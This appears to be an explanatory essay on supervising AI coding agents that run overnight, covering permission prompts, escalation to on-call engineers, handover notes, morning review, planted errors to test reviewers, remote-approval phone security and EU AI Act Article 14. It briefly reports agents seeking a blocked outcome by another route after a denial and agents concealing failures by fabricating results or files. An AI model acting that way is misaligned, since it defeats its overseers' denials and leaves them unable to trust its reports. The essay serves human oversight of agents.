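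Those denials came with reasons, however. When a request expires, the agent has less to guide its next attempt and may choose a worse alternative, as with Claude's public website. OpenAI therefore instructs Codex not to seek the same outcome another way after a denial. Repeated denials can also stop an overnight run, because Codex ends the turn and Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

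The agent should also distinguish a refusal from a lack of response. When OpenAI's automated reviewer times out, Codex receives a message saying that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. In the invoice example, nobody has judged the deletion, so the developer still has to decide on it in the morning.

Pausing leaves the decision with the person, but the situation may change before they answer. Suppose an agent asks at 23:30 for permission to delete some old database tables, and the developer doesn't see the request until 07:30. A colleague overseas may have added new records to those tables overnight, and tapping "allow" would delete those too. If the request has expired by then, the agent must ask again with current information.

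Claude Code mostly pauses when nobody answers. According to Anthropic's documentation, permission prompts and questions stay open until the user answers, so the 60-second limit that Alders criticised no longer seems to apply to them. Other dialogs sent to the phone, such as the choice of model after a safety refusal, close after five minutes by default, and Claude Code continues as if the user had chosen no action.

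Continuing makes sense when a wrong guess is cheap. If q is the chance that the agent guesses wrong, L the loss if it does, and W the cost of waiting, continuing has the lower expected cost when:

q × L < W

For the rounding question, the agent has perhaps a 50% chance of choosing wrong, and changing the choice later would take an hour. The expected loss from guessing is half an hour, while pausing the whole run until 07:30 would waste almost nine hours. Suppose the deletion has only a 5% chance of being a mistake, but rebuilding the tables would take colleagues 300 hours. The expected loss is then 15 hours, so the agent should wait.

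This comparison counts an idle hour for an agent the same as an hour of a person's work, which favours continuing. W is also much smaller if the agent has other work to do while it waits. The larger problem is that nobody knows L in advance for the worst cases. In those cases, a fixed rule to refuse is safer than letting the agent estimate its own chance of being wrong.

### Reaching the developer, or someone else

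People stop responding to alerts when they get too many. Ou cites a 2023 survey in which computer-security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Ou also mentions the AI company Galileo's target of sending 10% to 15% of an agent's decisions to a person. At that rate, the invoice agent would send 60 to 90 requests if it made 600 decisions overnight, compared with one silent notification and one call under the developer's rules.

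Junction's *How to Build an After-Hours Approval Routine for Agent Runs* recommends deciding in advance which requests to answer from a phone, which to defer and which should stop the run. Junction sells a tool for this and offers no trial results, but the advice is sensible because people make poor rules just after an alarm wakes them.

The call at 02:15 also has to reach the developer. Claude Code has no separate notification settings for each kind of event, so the developer can't make the app ring for a locked database but not for old tables. An iPhone's Focus mode, which many people use at night, can also suppress or delay the app's notifications. A company would probably have to connect the agent to the paging system it already uses for server failures.

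If the developer doesn't respond within ten minutes, the paging system calls the engineer on duty. But the engineer can't open the session on their own phone, because remote access is tied to the developer's account. If they used the developer's password, nobody could tell who had approved what. It would be better to run the agent on a computer the engineer can log in to, and to give them a tested command for stopping it.

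The engineer needs to know what has failed, what is safe to do and how soon someone has to act, but doesn't need to settle the rounding question. In this case, the engineer answers at 02:31, asks the overseas office to copy out its entries, and restarts the database.

If the engineer hadn't answered, the agent would have stopped using the database and sent the overseas office a message explaining whom to contact. The colleagues would have lost several hours but kept their entries. The list of people to call has to end with an action the agent can safely take if nobody answers. Its designer also has to plan for one broken server causing ten agents to call the same engineer.

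### The handover note

The developer comes back at 07:30 and doesn't know that any of this has happened. A handover note should contain:

- the task, and the developer's changes to the plan
- what the agent has finished, what is half-finished and what is still running
- each choice the agent made alone, the alternative and how to switch to it
- each refused or expired request, and what the agent did instead
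- every change outside the branch, and how to undo it
- whom the paging system called, when, and what they did
- where to find the raw record.

The agent should update the note throughout the night. If it had written the note only at the end, the engineer would have had nothing to read at 02:31, and a crash would have left the developer without a note.

An agent can't be relied on to report all of this accurately. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results or fabricating files. A program can compile the refused requests and outside changes directly from the action log, so that the developer depends on the agent only to explain its reasons.

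### The morning review

The developer now reviews finished units of work, such as the new tax calculation with its tests, or the comparison of invoices. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review because people can judge related actions together. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro already leaves research agents running overnight, and they return finished pull requests for review by morning. This shows that the arrangement is practical, but it doesn't show how many mistakes reviewers catch.

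Batches also let mistakes compound. If the agent misread the tax rules at 20:00, all the work it based on that misreading until 07:30 may be wrong. Smaller batches would limit the damage, but someone would have to review them at night.

Mitchell and colleagues also want reviewers to check agents' summaries against the raw logs. Suppose the agent took 600 actions, 20 of which affected something outside the branch. The developer reads all 20, plus a random 30 of the other 580. At half a minute each, this takes 25 minutes.

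If the agent's summary misdescribed 58 of those 580 actions, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If it misdescribed only three, the chance is about 15%. A random sample can therefore reveal that a summary is generally unreliable, but it will usually miss a single false statement, so the developer reads every action with outside effects.

### Testing and protecting the reviewer

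A developer who reviews agents' work every morning may gradually pay less attention to it. Planted errors, such as a changed figure in the comparison report, could reveal this. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a developer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or get more training. The software must remove the planted error afterwards, whether or not anyone has caught it.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers showed that this can work as a measurement with AI agents, but it did not show whether regular tests make people more careful.

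A few tests also give only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. If the developer gets one planted error a week and catches five out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 81%. A company would learn more by combining results across a team.

There is less evidence from AI agents on breaks, rotation and shifts. In Mackworth's radar research, people who alternated watching with rest kept up their performance, but someone reading invoices and code may tire differently. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between tasks, or between working with and without AI, partly to slow the loss of skill. They also want several people to share long or high-stakes runs in shifts.

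At each change of shift, the new supervisor has to read up on the agent's work. If that takes ten minutes, a supervisor on a half-hour shift spends a third of it reading. Each change also creates another chance to lose a detail between supervisors.

Mitchell and colleagues would also separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval. The developer may have promised the new invoices by Friday and so have a reason to overlook a doubtful result. Remote control apps tend to make this separation difficult, because only the person who started the agent can answer its prompts. A company can still require someone else to approve the pull request or the release. The main drawback is that this person will know less about the work and need enough time to read it. None of the agent studies described so far has tested whether separate reviewers catch more errors.

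Companies could also monitor reviewers continuously. Mitchell and colleagues list signs of declining attention, such as approving just as often but in less time, disagreeing less as the day goes on, or no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed may also try to look attentive, for example by leaving a diff open while they do something else.

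Planted errors are harder to game, because the reviewer has to find them, but they are also a form of surveillance. An employer could reduce the harm by reporting results only for teams, deleting individual records quickly and keeping them out of pay decisions. Employees would still have to trust the employer to follow these rules. Mitchell and colleagues leave the trade-off to further work.

### The phone as a way in

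Anyone who can approve an agent's commands from a phone can, in effect, run commands on the agent's computer. Losing that phone is therefore more serious than losing one that only displays the agent's progress.

Anthropic's Trusted Devices setting is in beta and off by default. To view or steer a session with it on, users must register each device shortly after a full sign-in and must have signed in within the last 18 hours. After that, they can renew the sign-in with a face scan, fingerprint or passkey. A registered phone with a recent sign-in requires no further check, so a thief who takes it unlocked could have hours to use it.

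The owner of a lost phone can remove it in their account settings, which cancels its access immediately. If they can't sign in, an administrator can sign them out everywhere. Turning on Trusted Devices doesn't protect sessions that have already started, including those of long-running agents.

OpenAI's equivalent requires the phone and computer to use the same account and workspace, and the user must complete any extra sign-in steps set for them. *Codex Remote GA* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that since June each phone must also be paired separately with each computer it controls, so that someone who steals one device's credentials can't use them to reach an unpaired computer. Vaughan adds that OpenAI's relay can't read the session's contents. Anthropic stores the transcript on its servers while Remote Control is connected, which keeps devices in sync but puts another copy of the work outside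 the user's company.

GitHub lets administrators block remote control of sessions on particular computers or require the company's single sign-on, according to its *Limit remote control to managed devices* (2026). An administrator could forbid phone access to agents on a computer that can reach customer records, but still allow it elsewhere.

Some apps allow approval from a locked phone. Sesh's *Remote control for every coding agent* advertises allowing an action from the iPhone's lock screen "without unlocking", or from a watch. App makers can instead require authentication for an action, using a setting that an Apple engineer points to in *App Intents vs. Lock Screen*. An app could reasonably let people deny an action or stop the agent while the phone is locked, but require them to unlock it before allowing anything. A stranger who picks up the phone could then delay the work but not approve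 a deletion.

Afterwards, the company needs to know who approved what. In a design by the developer kcirtapfromspace, the phone requires Face ID and then signs the approval with a key stored on the device. The signature covers the exact operation and its target, and the request has an expiry time. Such a record would show that the approver had allowed the agent to delete these specific tables before 01:00, but not that they had read the request.

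Products keep records in different places. Anthropic logs all operations in its cloud sessions for audit, but its Remote Control sessions run on the user's computer, outside that environment. Codex by default saves Auto-review transcripts on the user's computer, where the person whose decisions they record can usually edit them. A company that may need the record in a dispute should keep a copy elsewhere.

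### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system, and to stop it in "a safe state", which may take more than a stop button if an agent has locked a database. The oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14 doesn't specify how often to check, how quickly to respond or whom to call if the first person doesn't answer.

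These rules are not yet in force for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement (Shumaker, *EU AI Act*, 2026). The rules for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates this year, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use rather than its hours, so an agent that rewrites invoicing software doesn't become high-risk by running overnight, though one that ranks job applicants probably would be high-risk whenever it ran.
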